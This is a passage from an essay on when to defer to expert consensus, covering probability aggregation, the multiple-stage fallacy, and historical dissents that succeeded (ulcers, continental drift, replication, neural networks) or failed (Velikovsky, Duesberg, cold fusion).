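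A dissenter could therefore be right that each of her premises has majority support among experts, while her critic is also right that no expert accepts her conclusion. Every expert thinks her argument has a flaw, so she can't claim their support, but most of them would reject any particular objection to it, so the critic can't claim that they have found the flaw.

The answer depends partly on what the experts are good at judging. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, List considers people who each have a 65% chance of being right about each of two premises. If both premises are true and their judgments are independent, each person has only a 42% chance (0.65²) of accepting both. In a large group, a majority vote on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it even though it is true, while separate votes on the premises would almost certainly accept both. With five true premises,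 each person would need a chance of about 87% or more of being right on each one for a vote on the conclusion to be reliable.

List also gives a case where voting on the premises does worse. A space shuttle is safe only if all its components work. Suppose one is faulty, and each expert has a better than even chance of noticing that something is wrong but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part. If the experts vote on each component separately, they will probably pass them all and launch an unsafe shuttle, but they will probably stop the launch if they vote directly on whether the shuttle is safe.

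Bovens and Rabinowicz, in *Democracy and Argument*, agree that voting on premises is usually more accurate than voting on the conclusion, and find that it is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. They think a vote on the conclusion can do better in small groups, among less competent voters, or when the conclusion was unlikely to begin with. List, however, doubts their way of measuring accuracy, because a test for a very rare disease could score highly on it by always giving a negative result.

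These results all assume that the experts judge independently of each other. The space shuttle case is still a useful warning to anyone who has answered each objection separately and concluded that nothing is wrong, because experts can sometimes recognise a bad argument before they can identify the bad premise.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky objects to a common way of using the chain rule to make an event look improbable, which is to list many stages on the way to it, give each a middling probability and multiply. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* sets out his argument that this method can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that go on to happen.

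His main example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver divided the contest into six stages, from an early free-for-all to a possible fight at the party convention, and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each one. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reprints his explanation. Multiplying the six chances gives 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

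By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. On Silver's numbers he should then have had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%. Yudkowsky criticizes this gap more than the original 2%. He accepts that a low initial estimate might have been reasonable, but thinks Silver was wrong to assume that Trump, after passing four stages, would still have only an even chance at each remaining one.

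Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes with this method. They may fail to use conditional probabilities, or know that they should but adjust too little. Someone who writes "given that Trump wins the first four stages" may still find it hard to imagine how different the race would look if he had. They may also forget that there is more than one way to reach the outcome. In Dora's case, the railway company might find another route if a landowner refuses to sell. And people tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so the answer shrinks with each added stage, and a sceptic who dislikes the conclusion will be tempted to add more.

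Silver later agreed that his number was too low. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports his explanation that the early figures were subjective odds, not the output of a statistical model. He thought there was too little data for a model because the modern nomination process dated only from 1972. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the site MetaFilter, quotes him as saying that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate. To reach that range with the same odds at each of six stages, he would have needed about 70% per stage instead of 50%. Few people could say confidently which of those numbers was right for a stage called "winnowing", but using 70% at all six stages makes the final estimate about seven times higher.

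Jeff Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had a personal reason to, because Yudkowsky had called one of his blog posts a ridiculous and egregious example of the fallacy. In it, Kaufman estimated the chance of success for cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

Kaufman replies that he did use conditional probabilities. For example, he thought it fairly unlikely that reviving someone as a computer simulation would prove too expensive, because a society advanced enough to do it would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He knew of no other way of reviving someone that was likely enough to matter, and gave physical revival less than a 0.1% chance. He admits that an early version of his estimate had so many "other" categories that they alone added up to a 75% chance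 of failure, but says that he later fixed this. He also wasn't trying to reach a low number, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He concedes that it is very hard to properly imagine having seen the earlier stages succeed, and that this is a reason to take such estimates less seriously. But he thinks that listing the steps helps people notice what could go wrong, and that the alternative is usually to guess. He points out that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will end up buying by estimating the share who complete each step, and that this works much better than guessing the total.

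That comparison is less helpful than it looks. A business can watch thousands of customers, count how many leave at each step, and see how many of those who reach the last step buy. It doesn't have to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. Nobody can collect such counts for Trump's first nomination or for cryonics. Neither Yudkowsky nor Kaufman offers much evidence about how the method performs on unique events. Yudkowsky relies on two examples, one of which has no known outcome, and Kaufman ends by asking readers to send more. The three errors are real, but Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes further than his evidence supports.

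### Stories that sound too likely

People also make the opposite mistake. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had been deeply concerned with discrimination as a student. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy.

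Professional forecasters made the same mistake. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave higher numbers. Adding the invasion made the scenario less probable, but it also made it more convincing because it supplied a reason for the break.

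So people may overrate a claim when they hear it as one coherent story and underrate it when they see it as a list of stages. Arbital notes that the multiple-stage fallacy may sound more persuasive to readers who have heard of the conjunction fallacy. Such readers know that adding details makes a claim less probable, and may accept a low final probability without checking the estimates multiplied to get it.

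Giving middling probabilities to many requirements can make a claim look too improbable, and giving them to many alternatives can have the opposite effect. Suppose Dora lists ten organisations that might rescue the line if the government withdrew its subsidy, and gives each a 10% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one will help is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. But if all ten would help in an economic boom and none would otherwise, the chance is still 10%. And if the right estimate for each organisation is 1%, the chance is at most 10% however their decisions are related.

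Saying that a claim needs many things to go right, or that it could come true in many ways, often does not help settle an argument, because the same numbers can be described either way. "The line will pay" requires five premises to hold, so "the line will lose money" requires only one of them to fail.

### Splitting a premise in two

Suppose Dora's neighbour objects that keeping to budget is two premises, one about the track and one about the stations. Dora gave the original premise 0.9. She might now give 0.96 to the track staying on budget and 0.94 to the stations doing so if the track does, which still multiplies to about 0.9. If she gives each half 0.9, her credence that the builders will keep to budget drops to 0.81. That drop is justified only if thinking about the halves has shown her a risk she had missed.

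The number of premises alone therefore can't show that a claim is improbable. Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI risk has six premises, but another writer could have stated it in three or twelve. Adding a new requirement does make a claim less probable. If Dora also claimed that the line would reopen by next summer, her claim would be less likely to be true because it would rule out more possibilities.

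Deferring premise by premise fails this test, which credences should pass. Suppose Dora and the planners each split all five premises into two equally likely parts without changing their minds. Dora now gives 0.95 to each of the ten premises, and the planners give 0.71. If she averages her credence with theirs on each premise and multiplies the results, her answer falls from 0.17 to 0.15. With finer and finer splits, it approaches 0.14. If she joins everything into a single premise, it rises to 0.31. Her credence can therefore more than double, from 0.14 to 0.31, because of how she wrote the argument down, even though nobody has learned anything about railways.

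Someone who defers premise by premise therefore needs a reason for dividing the argument where she does. A good reason is that different parts have different experts. If the same planners judge the whole line, splitting their opinion into ten parts doesn't give Dora ten separate reasons for doubt.

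## Historical challenges to expert opinion that were vindicated

If a field's errors share a cause, one person could be right on many points where the whole field is wrong. Four successful challenges give some idea of when this happens. One was narrow and concerned the cause of stomach ulcers. The other three were broad and attacked the belief that continents stay in place, the research methods of social psychology, and the view that programmers have to write intelligence into a machine as rules. The challengers may have succeeded because they kept most of the field's data, made at least one claim that others could test on its own, were insiders, or had support from a neighbouring field.

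### Bacteria and ulcers

In the early 1980s most specialists thought that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum (the first part of the intestine). They had good evidence, since drugs that reduced acid healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo, according to *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*, a post on Science-Based Medicine, a site where doctors assess medical claims. Most doctors believed that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to live there for long.

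Robin Warren, a pathologist in Perth, Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979. Barry Marshall, a doctor still in training, joined him in 1981, and in 1982 they studied 100 patients. Marshall and Warren (1984) reported in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis* that almost everyone with an ulcer had the bacteria. They also found the bacteria in 38 of the 40 patients whose stomach lining was actively inflamed, but in only 2 of the 31 with no inflammation. They wrote that a study of this kind couldn't prove cause and effect, but they believed the bacteria probably helped cause ulcers.

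Marshall and Warren rejected the standard explanation of one disease, peptic ulcer, and the belief that the stomach is sterile. They accepted everything else, including the drug trials, and made use of the fact, already known to specialists, that ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. Doctors thought only one ulcer drug, a compound of bismuth, made relapse less likely, and Marshall and Warren pointed out that it also killed the bacteria they had found in the stomach.

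The philosopher Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997) describes how other researchers reacted to Marshall's claim that a bacterium caused ulcers. An Australian conference accepted 59 of 67 submissions but rejected his. Martin Blaser, a specialist in infectious diseases, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought he was a madman, but later became a leading researcher on the bacterium. Bacteriologists soon agreed that the bacterium lived in the stomach, because they could see it and grow it. Gastroenterologists took much longer to accept that it caused ulcers, because they already had an explanation and a treatment that worked.

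They had also seen similar ideas fail. Early in the twentieth century, researchers blamed ulcers on other bacteria, but their colleagues could not reproduce the results. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) searched the medical literature from the decade before his study and concluded that researchers had already abandoned the bacterial theory, though historians usually say that Palmer ended it.

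Marshall swallowed a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, but no ulcer. He and his colleagues got better evidence by treating 100 patients who had both the infection and a duodenal ulcer between 1985 and 1987. Within a year, ulcers returned in 84% of those who still had the bacteria and 21% of those who didn't. Critics suggested that the bismuth in the treatment might have healed the ulcers other than by killing the bacteria, so Austrian researchers tried antibiotics without bismuth. They reported in 1993 that ulcers came back in 85% of patients who took only an acid-reducing drug and 2% of those who also took antibiotics.

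*Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), the report of a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health, recommended antibiotics for every infected ulcer patient. Most specialists had accepted Marshall and Warren's view within about a decade of their first reports, before the two won the Nobel Prize in 2005. The older view was partly right, since the panel advised giving acid-reducing drugs along with the antibiotics and noted that most infected people never get an ulcer.

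A Greek general practitioner, John Lykoudis, had reached much the same conclusion in 1958. He treated ulcers with antibiotics and eventually claimed nearly perfect results in 30,000 patients. A medical journal rejected his paper, and a disciplinary committee fined him. In 1967 he asked the health minister to arrange a trial in which 50 patients would get his treatment and 50 the usual one, but the minister refused. According to Science-Based Medicine, he was probably treated unfairly, but his case had a serious weakness because he never identified a bacterium. Other doctors had to rely on his and his patients' reports, whereas anyone with a microscope could check what Warren had seen.

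### Continental drift

In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and had since drifted apart. Geologists already knew that distant continents shared many fossils and rock formations. Many European geologists thought that land had once connected the continents and then sunk to become ocean floor. Most American geologists believed that continents and oceans were permanent.

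Wegener rejected both views but accepted most of the evidence, including the fossils, the rocks and isostasy, the finding that continents float on denser material beneath them. Isostasy was a problem for the European view, because a floating continent can't simply sink. If the continents had once been joined and the land between them hadn't sunk, they must have moved apart. His dissent was broad, since it changed the explanation of mountains, ancient climates and the spread of species, and it contradicted specialists in several fields.

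American geologists were especially hostile to the idea that continents move. According to the historian Oreskes in *Continental Drift*, geologists discussed several possible mechanisms, so the usual explanation for this hostility, that nobody could say what moved the continents, is false. Arthur Holmes, for instance, suggested that heat from radioactivity drove slow currents in the rock below, which carried the continents along. His suggestion is close to the modern view.

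She instead attributes the rejection of drift to three earlier commitments. American geologists thought a good scientist weighs several hypotheses against the evidence, and Wegener seemed to have chosen his theory first and then looked for support. They had also used one version of isostasy to predict the effects of gravity across the United States very precisely, and drift conflicted with that version. Finally, they interpreted the past by assuming it worked like the present. For example, they inferred ancient climates from fossil animals, and drift implied that such inferences could be wrong.

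In 1933 two geologists proposed that narrow strips of land, like the isthmus of Panama, had once linked the continents and later sunk. Oreskes points out that the only evidence for these strips was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but most American geologists accepted the idea anyway.

Wegener's critics also had better reasons. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these were far too weak. Wegener also cited measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving more than ten metres a year, at least a hundred times faster than the few centimetres a year that continents really move. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* adds that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, and that the huge ice age Wegener's supporters described there was hard to reconcile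 with warm conditions in the north.

Historians still disagree about how reasonable the Americans were to reject drift. Many think the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium in New York were good enough to justify it, but *American Intransigence* (2007) argues that they were not. John Milsom, on the other hand, complains that Oreskes has no feel for how geologists thought in the 1950s and 1960s. He says most of them worked on land, and what they knew of the ocean floor didn't suggest that it was very interesting.

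The evidence that settled the question came mainly from geophysics and the ocean floor. In the 1950s two British groups studied the magnetism of old rocks and found that the rocks had moved relative to the Earth's magnetic poles. Either the poles or the continents had moved, and comparisons between India and Australia pointed to the continents. The American geologist Harry Hess then suggested that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges and spreads outwards. Other researchers saw how to test this. The Earth's magnetic field has reversed many times, and lava records the field's direction as it cools, so a spreading sea floor should carry parallel stripes of opposite magnetism. By 1966 scientists had found the stripes in data from surveys funded by the US Navy. Within a few years most geologists accepted that continents move, more than half a century after Wegener first proposed it.

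Wegener's theory of continental drift was right that the continents had moved, but wrong about how fast and about what moved them. Anyone who judged the theory as a whole in 1925 was correct to reject it. But it was a mistake to dismiss the movement itself because of the errors about force and speed, since there was separate evidence for it from fossils and rocks. A geologist in 1930 could reasonably have thought drift fairly unlikely, but had little excuse for calling it unscientific.

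### The methods of social psychology

Social psychologists used to treat a statistically significant result in a respected journal as good evidence that an effect was real. A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn showed how easily researchers could get such results when no effect existed. Suppose a researcher measures two outcomes, adds more participants if the first batch is disappointing, drops a condition that doesn't help, and tries adjusting for sex. If she reports whichever version works, she can find a significant effect about 61% of the time when none exists. The three made such choices in a real experiment and got a significant result implying that listening to the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost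 a year and a half younger.

In 2011 a leading journal published nine experiments in which the psychologist Daryl Bem appeared to show that people can sense future events. Bem had largely followed his field's normal methods, so readers had to either take precognition seriously or start doubting those methods.

The critics' dissent was broad because thousands of findings depended on the methods they attacked. But they still accepted that experiments and statistics can reveal how people think, and most of them did not claim that any particular finding was false. They had also identified a shared cause of error, which was that researchers across the field made the same flexible choices and journals mostly published studies with positive results.

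Jacob Cohen had made a similar argument in 1962, when he calculated that a typical study in the field had less than an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Psychologists barely changed their methods for decades. They began to do so when researchers repeated published studies and counted how many findings held up.

The best-known count of how many psychology findings replicate came from the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers organised by the social psychologist Brian Nosek. They repeated 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. They used the original materials where they could, consulted the original researchers, and wrote down their plans in advance. Of the original studies, 97 had reported significant results. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded,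 but only 35 did. The effects in the replications were on average about half their original size. About a quarter of the social psychology findings replicated, compared with about half of those in cognitive psychology.

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the replications had differed too much from the originals. For example, one original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. The Many Labs 2 project tested this kind of objection by repeating 28 findings, each in dozens of laboratories, with about 15,000 participants from 36 countries. It reported in 2018 that 15 of the 28 held up and that results varied little from place to place. Differences in setting therefore can't explain most of the failures.

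In 2026 an even larger project, SCORE, reported on 274 findings from 164 papers across the social sciences. The replications were large enough to have a better than 99% chance of detecting each effect at its original size. About 55% of the findings held up, according to Stewart-Williams in *Should We Trust Social Science Research?*, or 49% when counted by paper, according to in.gr's *Κρίση αξιοπιστίας* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested*, reports that success rates were similar in economics, education, business, sociology and political science. Someone who responded to the 2015 results by trusting economists instead of psychologists would therefore have gained very little.

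These counts are much better grounds for doubting the methods than for denying the findings. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) shows that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether an effect replicated. Combining each SCORE finding with its replication gave evidence of a real effect in 59% to 81% of cases, depending on the statistical method. Someone who had declared all of social psychology false would have been wrong about a large part of it.

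Psychologists accepted the main criticism unusually quickly. Within about five years of 2011, many were publishing their study plans in advance and sharing their data. But the reforms are still incomplete. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report that teams reran the analyses of 64 articles from 2024 and 2025. Starting from the raw data, the teams could fully reproduce the published numbers for only 28% of the articles. This tests record-keeping, so it doesn't show how many of the effects are real.

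### Neural networks and symbolic AI

For several decades from the 1960s, most AI researchers thought that the way to build an intelligent machine was to represent knowledge in symbols and write rules for manipulating them, an approach known as symbolic AI. Its main rival was the neural network, a program made of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or weights. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting its weights, so nobody writes the rules for it.

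The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had introduced an early version, the perceptron, in 1958. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this type have severe limits. The simplest example is a network that has to answer "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Call the weights a and b and the threshold t. The four possible cases require that:

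- with both inputs off, 0 ≤ t
- with only the first on, a > t
- with only the second on, b > t
- with both on, a + b ≤ t

The second and third conditions together mean that a + b is more than 2t. Since t is not negative, a + b is more than t, which contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights will work.

Adding a layer of units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. One middle unit can turn on when at least one input is on, another can turn on when both are, and the output can be "yes" when the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert knew that extra layers made networks more powerful. But nobody had a good way to find the weights for the middle units, and Minsky and Papert thought research on larger networks would probably be "sterile".

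The people who kept working on neural networks accepted the proof and rejected the guess. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that a method called backpropagation could train networks with middle layers. It works backwards from the network's errors to calculate how much each weight contributed to them, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Others had invented versions of it earlier, but after 1986 it became widely known. If the guess was wrong and networks could learn what they needed from examples, much of the knowledge that researchers were writing into their programs by hand was unnecessary.

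For a long time the critics still seemed right. In the 1990s neural networks could read handwritten numbers on cheques, but on many other tasks simpler statistical methods did as well or better with less computing power. By the early 2000s only a few groups still thought large networks were the best route to machine intelligence.

A result in 2012 changed most people's minds. It came in a competition based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Programs learned from 1.2 million pictures, then had five guesses per picture to identify objects in new ones, choosing from 1,000 categories. A network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next best team. Within about two years, nearly all the leading teams used neural networks. The 2012 result came 43 years after *Perceptrons* and 26 years after the paper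 on backpropagation.

The 2012 network still used backpropagation, with some technical improvements, much faster chips and far more data. A sceptic in 1995 who said that neural networks performed poorly was therefore right about the networks of the time, but wrong if they concluded that neural networks would always do so.

The losing teams' programs in the 2012 ImageNet competition, like the winner's, learned from examples rather than using symbolic AI. But they learned from features that people had chosen by hand, such as patterns of edges. The competition therefore directly tested whether a network could learn better features than experts could design. It provided weaker evidence about whether machines need written rules to reason.

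### What the successful challengers had in common

The table compares the cases on the three possible explanations.

| Challenge | Kept most of the field's data? | Had a part that others could test alone? | Insiders, or support from a neighbouring field? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulcers | Yes | Yes, from the start | Insiders, with early support from bacteriologists |
| Continental drift | Yes | Not decisively until the 1950s and 1960s | Wegener was an outsider; geophysicists later supplied the evidence |
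| Social psychology | No | Yes, one study at a time | Insiders |
| Neural networks | Yes, including the proofs against them | Yes, but computers were too slow for decades | Insiders, with support from psychologists and physicists |

The first explanation fails for social psychology, where the critics doubted the published findings themselves. But they kept the field's standards. A psychologist who believed in experiments had little reason to object when other people repeated hers with more participants. The other challengers also argued from facts their opponents accepted, such as that ulcers tend to return or that continents float. This fits Vavova's point that disagreement should worry people when it suggests that they are wrong by their own standards. Challengers can produce such a disagreement by keeping the field's data, but evidently there are other ways to do it.

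The second explanation does better, and it also helps explain why some challenges took much longer than others. The challenges differed most in how long people had to wait for a convincing test. Anyone with enough participants could repeat a psychology experiment in 2011, while Wegener's supporters needed surveys of the sea floor that nobody had carried out. Once a convincing test existed, most experts changed their minds within several years. A testable claim was not enough for Lykoudis, because nobody would test it. Breadth doesn't explain the differences in timing, since the broad challenge to social psychology succeeded faster than the narrow one about ulcers.

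Support from within the field or a neighbouring one is the weakest of the three explanations. Wegener had no standing as a geologist, and the geologists who backed him, including Holmes and the South African Alexander du Toit, didn't persuade the Americans. The condition is also easy to meet, because almost any challenger can find a sympathetic specialist in a neighbouring field. Such support seems to matter when specialists from a neighbouring field bring a new way of checking the claim, as the geophysicists did with magnetism.

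These four successes show how a small amount of evidence can support a broad dissent, though they can't show how likely a challenge with these features is to succeed, since many failed challengers may have had them too. Nobody had to repeat every study in social psychology, because the 100 that the Open Science Collaboration chose had relied on the same methods as thousands of others. Once the magnetic stripes showed that the sea floor spreads, geologists had to revise their views about mountains, fossils and ancient climates together. Success on ImageNet gave less support to a broad dissent, because recognising pictures and reasoning may need different methods. Researchers therefore had to test neural networks on one task after another, and some sceptics of deep learning still think that reasoning requires symbols.

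## Historical challenges that failed, and what base rate can be drawn

Some challengers who failed had the same advantages as those who succeeded. Peter Duesberg, who denied that HIV causes AIDS, was a distinguished insider. The chemists who announced cold fusion in 1989 made a claim that other laboratories could test within weeks. Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a new history of the solar system in 1950, was an outsider to every field he contradicted, but some of his predictions came true.

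### Velikovsky and Venus

In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the Russian-born psychoanalyst Velikovsky claimed that Jupiter had thrown out a giant comet, which passed close to the Earth in about 1500 BC and again some fifty years later. He thought these encounters explained the plagues of Egypt, the parting of the sea in Exodus, and the day the sun stood still for Joshua. He also claimed that the comet became the planet Venus after further near-collisions. His main evidence was that myths and ancient texts from many parts of the world describe similar disasters.

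For Velikovsky to be right that Venus was once a comet from Jupiter that came near the Earth, at least three groups of specialists had to be wrong. Such a comet would have had a long, narrow orbit, but Venus has the most nearly circular orbit of any planet. Astronomers knew that gravity couldn't have reshaped the orbit so quickly, so Velikovsky suggested that electric and magnetic forces had. Geologists had found no worldwide layer of debris of the right age. Historians' dates for Egyptian records didn't fit his story, and in a later book he moved a large part of Egyptian history by about five centuries.

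Velikovsky did offer a common cause for the experts' errors. He thought humanity had repressed the memory of these terrors, so scholars mistook eyewitness reports for metaphor. Repression might explain why historians misread old texts, but it can't explain why the orbit of Venus also contradicts his account. It also can't explain why researchers who later counted yearly layers in the Greenland ice back through the whole period found no trace of the catastrophe.

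The astronomer Carl Sagan recalled discussing the book with a professor of Semitic studies, who thought the ancient history was nonsense but was impressed by the astronomy. Sagan's view was roughly the opposite. A claim that spans several fields can easily mislead specialists, since each sees the errors in their own field and gives the rest the benefit of the doubt.

Velikovsky's supporters pointed out that he had correctly expected Venus to be hot and Jupiter to give off radio waves. In 1962 a physicist and an astronomer wrote to *Science* to give him credit for this, though they rejected his theory. But anyone who makes enough bold claims will get a few right, and Velikovsky never said how hot Venus would be and was wrong about the cause. Its surface is at about 460°C because a thick atmosphere of carbon dioxide traps heat, whereas he thought it was still cooling after a violent birth.

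Some scientists threatened to boycott the textbooks of his publisher, Macmillan, which handed the book to another firm. His admirers took this as a sign that his ideas had merit. The boycott threat is poor evidence of that, since people who are wrong can be badly treated too.

### Duesberg and HIV

Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, had helped identify a cancer-causing gene in a virus and belonged to the US National Academy of Sciences. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless. He later attributed AIDS to recreational drugs and to AZT, the first drug against HIV, and attributed AIDS in Africa to malnutrition and other effects of poverty. His doubts had some basis at first. Researchers could find the virus in only a small share of the immune cells that patients were losing, and nobody could explain how it destroyed the rest.

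Duesberg had to reject more and more as evidence came in, though his dissent, like Marshall and Warren's, looks limited to the cause of one disease. In 1995 the epidemiologist Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported on British men with severe haemophilia, some of whom had caught HIV from the blood products used to treat them. Among those without HIV, about 8 in 1,000 died each year, the same as before the epidemic. Among those with HIV, the rate had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. Both groups used blood products, so these couldn't explain the difference. From 1996, combinations of drugs that block HIV kept many patients alive who would otherwise have died. To keep his view, Duesberg had to believe that virologists, epidemiologists and the doctors who ran drug trials were all wrong, largely for different reasons.

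Duesberg's view had its greatest influence in South Africa. In 1999 President Thabo Mbeki announced that the government would not provide AZT because it was toxic, and he then questioned whether HIV caused AIDS. Duesberg served on Mbeki's advisory panel, according to a commentary on *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a declaration that HIV causes AIDS, according to *"Make America Healthy Again" will make the world sicker*, but the government didn't change course.

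Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*, calculated how many lives were lost because of this policy. They assumed that the country could have treated 5% of the patients who needed drugs in 2000, rising to 50% in 2005. For each year, they subtracted the share it did treat and multiplied the gap by the number of AIDS deaths. In 2005, the gap was 27 percentage points and there were 320,000 deaths, which gives 86,400 lives lost. The total for the six years is about 334,000. On their assumptions, these people would have lived 6.7 years longer on average. They also estimated that 35,000 babies were born with HIV because the government restricted a drug that makes mothers less likely to pass on the virus, even though its manufacturer had offered it free.

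The result depends heavily on how many people South Africa could have treated. The estimate falls to about 227,000 lives if coverage could have reached only 40% by 2005, and rises to about 503,000 with 70% coverage. The 50% assumption seems cautious, because neighbouring Namibia managed 71% and Botswana 85%. Nicoli Nattrass made a separate estimate by supposing that the whole country had matched the Western Cape, a province that defied the national policy. AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths* gives her figure as 343,000 preventable deaths between 1999 and 2007.

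The death counts behind the first estimate may be too high. Johnson, May and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, fitted a model to South Africa's death records and found that models not fitted to such records tend to overestimate deaths from HIV. They still concluded that adults would have gained another 2.7 million years of life by 2014 if the government had followed international guidelines promptly and promoted treatment harder. That figure includes the effect of delays after Mbeki left office in 2008, so denial can't account for all of it. No one can say how much of the toll to attribute to Duesberg either, since Mbeki objected to AZT before he questioned whether HIV causes AIDS. But hundreds of thousands of people probably died early because a government acted on a view that nearly every specialist had rejected.

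### Cold fusion

In March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, whose hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. One electrode was palladium, a metal that absorbs deuterium. They measured more heat than they could explain by the current or any chemical reaction, and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal.

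Pons and Fleischmann's claim was very narrow, since it concerned only one kind of apparatus on a laboratory bench. But nuclei repel each other strongly, and for them to fuse this fast at room temperature, the standard calculation of the rate had to be wrong by about fifty powers of ten. Physicists had also measured that two deuterium nuclei release a neutron about half the time when they fuse, so each watt of heat should come with about a trillion neutrons a second. That would have given anyone standing next to the jar a fatal dose within an hour. Pons and Fleischmann reported fewer than a millionth as many neutrons and were unharmed. So if they were right, physicists were wrong about both how often deuterium nuclei fuse and what that fusion produces.

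Like the critic who thinks a lava flow is young, they could have explained their result by giving up something much less important. Their heat calculation depended on how evenly the liquid mixed, how they had calibrated the thermometers, and whether any of the gases given off had recombined inside the jar. A mistake about any of these would have affected only this experiment. Someone who accepted the measurements could also have attributed the heat to an unknown source, a much weaker claim than fusion.

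A narrow claim can therefore have broad consequences, and the evidence for it has to outweigh the evidence for everything it would overturn. Groups at Caltech, MIT and Britain's Harwell laboratory looked for fusion and didn't find it. Georgia Tech announced that it had detected neutrons, then withdrew the claim within days because its detector was reacting to heat. Later that year a US Department of Energy panel found no convincing evidence. About thirty researchers funded by Google tried again from 2015 and reported in 2019 that they had found no evidence either.

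Scientists had not rejected the claim merely because it was surprising. In 1986 two physicists at IBM in Zurich had found a ceramic that conducted electricity without resistance at a higher temperature than many theorists thought possible. Other laboratories confirmed the result within months, and the two physicists won a Nobel Prize in 1987.

### Why famous cases don't give a frequency

These three failures and the four earlier successes don't show that unorthodox challengers are right about half the time, because the seven cases are not a random sample. Historians write about Wegener because he turned out to be right, and about Velikovsky because his book was a bestseller. Most challengers who turn out to be wrong leave no record except perhaps a rejected manuscript.

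Suppose people make 1,000 challenges to expert opinion and 10 of them are right. Historians write about 9 of the 10 successes and 9 of the 990 failures. A reader who counts the cases in their books will conclude that challengers are right half the time, when the true figure is 1%. The historical record can also understate how often challengers are right. If a correct challenger gives up or dies before anyone tests his idea, he counts as a failure or isn't counted. For example, a list drawn up in 1940 would have included Wegener among the failures.

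It is also unclear which challenges to count. The success rate is close to zero if we include every letter from a stranger telling a physics department that Einstein was wrong, and far higher if we include only specialists who doubt a single result in their own field. The replication projects in psychology and social science give a usable figure for these narrow doubts, because the organisers chose the studies before they knew the outcomes. About half the findings in the largest project held up, so someone who doubted a randomly chosen finding had a fair chance of being right. No comparable sample of sweeping challenges seems to exist. Lewis's remark that mavericks are more often wrong than right is very plausible, but he doesn't support it with a count.

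Lewis also gives a credence of one in 100,000 that anyone has ever produced cold fusion. He mentions the poor record of similar claims, but that record can't justify such a small number by itself, because we would need to know of something like 100,000 similar claims that had all failed. Most of his confidence has to come from his other main reason, how strongly scientists agree that cold fusion doesn't happen.

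Case histories can still refute the idea that an outsider can never be right, since one success is enough. Comparing successes with failures can also show which conditions matter and how. For example, Duesberg's standing didn't make him right, and cold fusion failed sooner because others could test it.

### Near-unanimous claims

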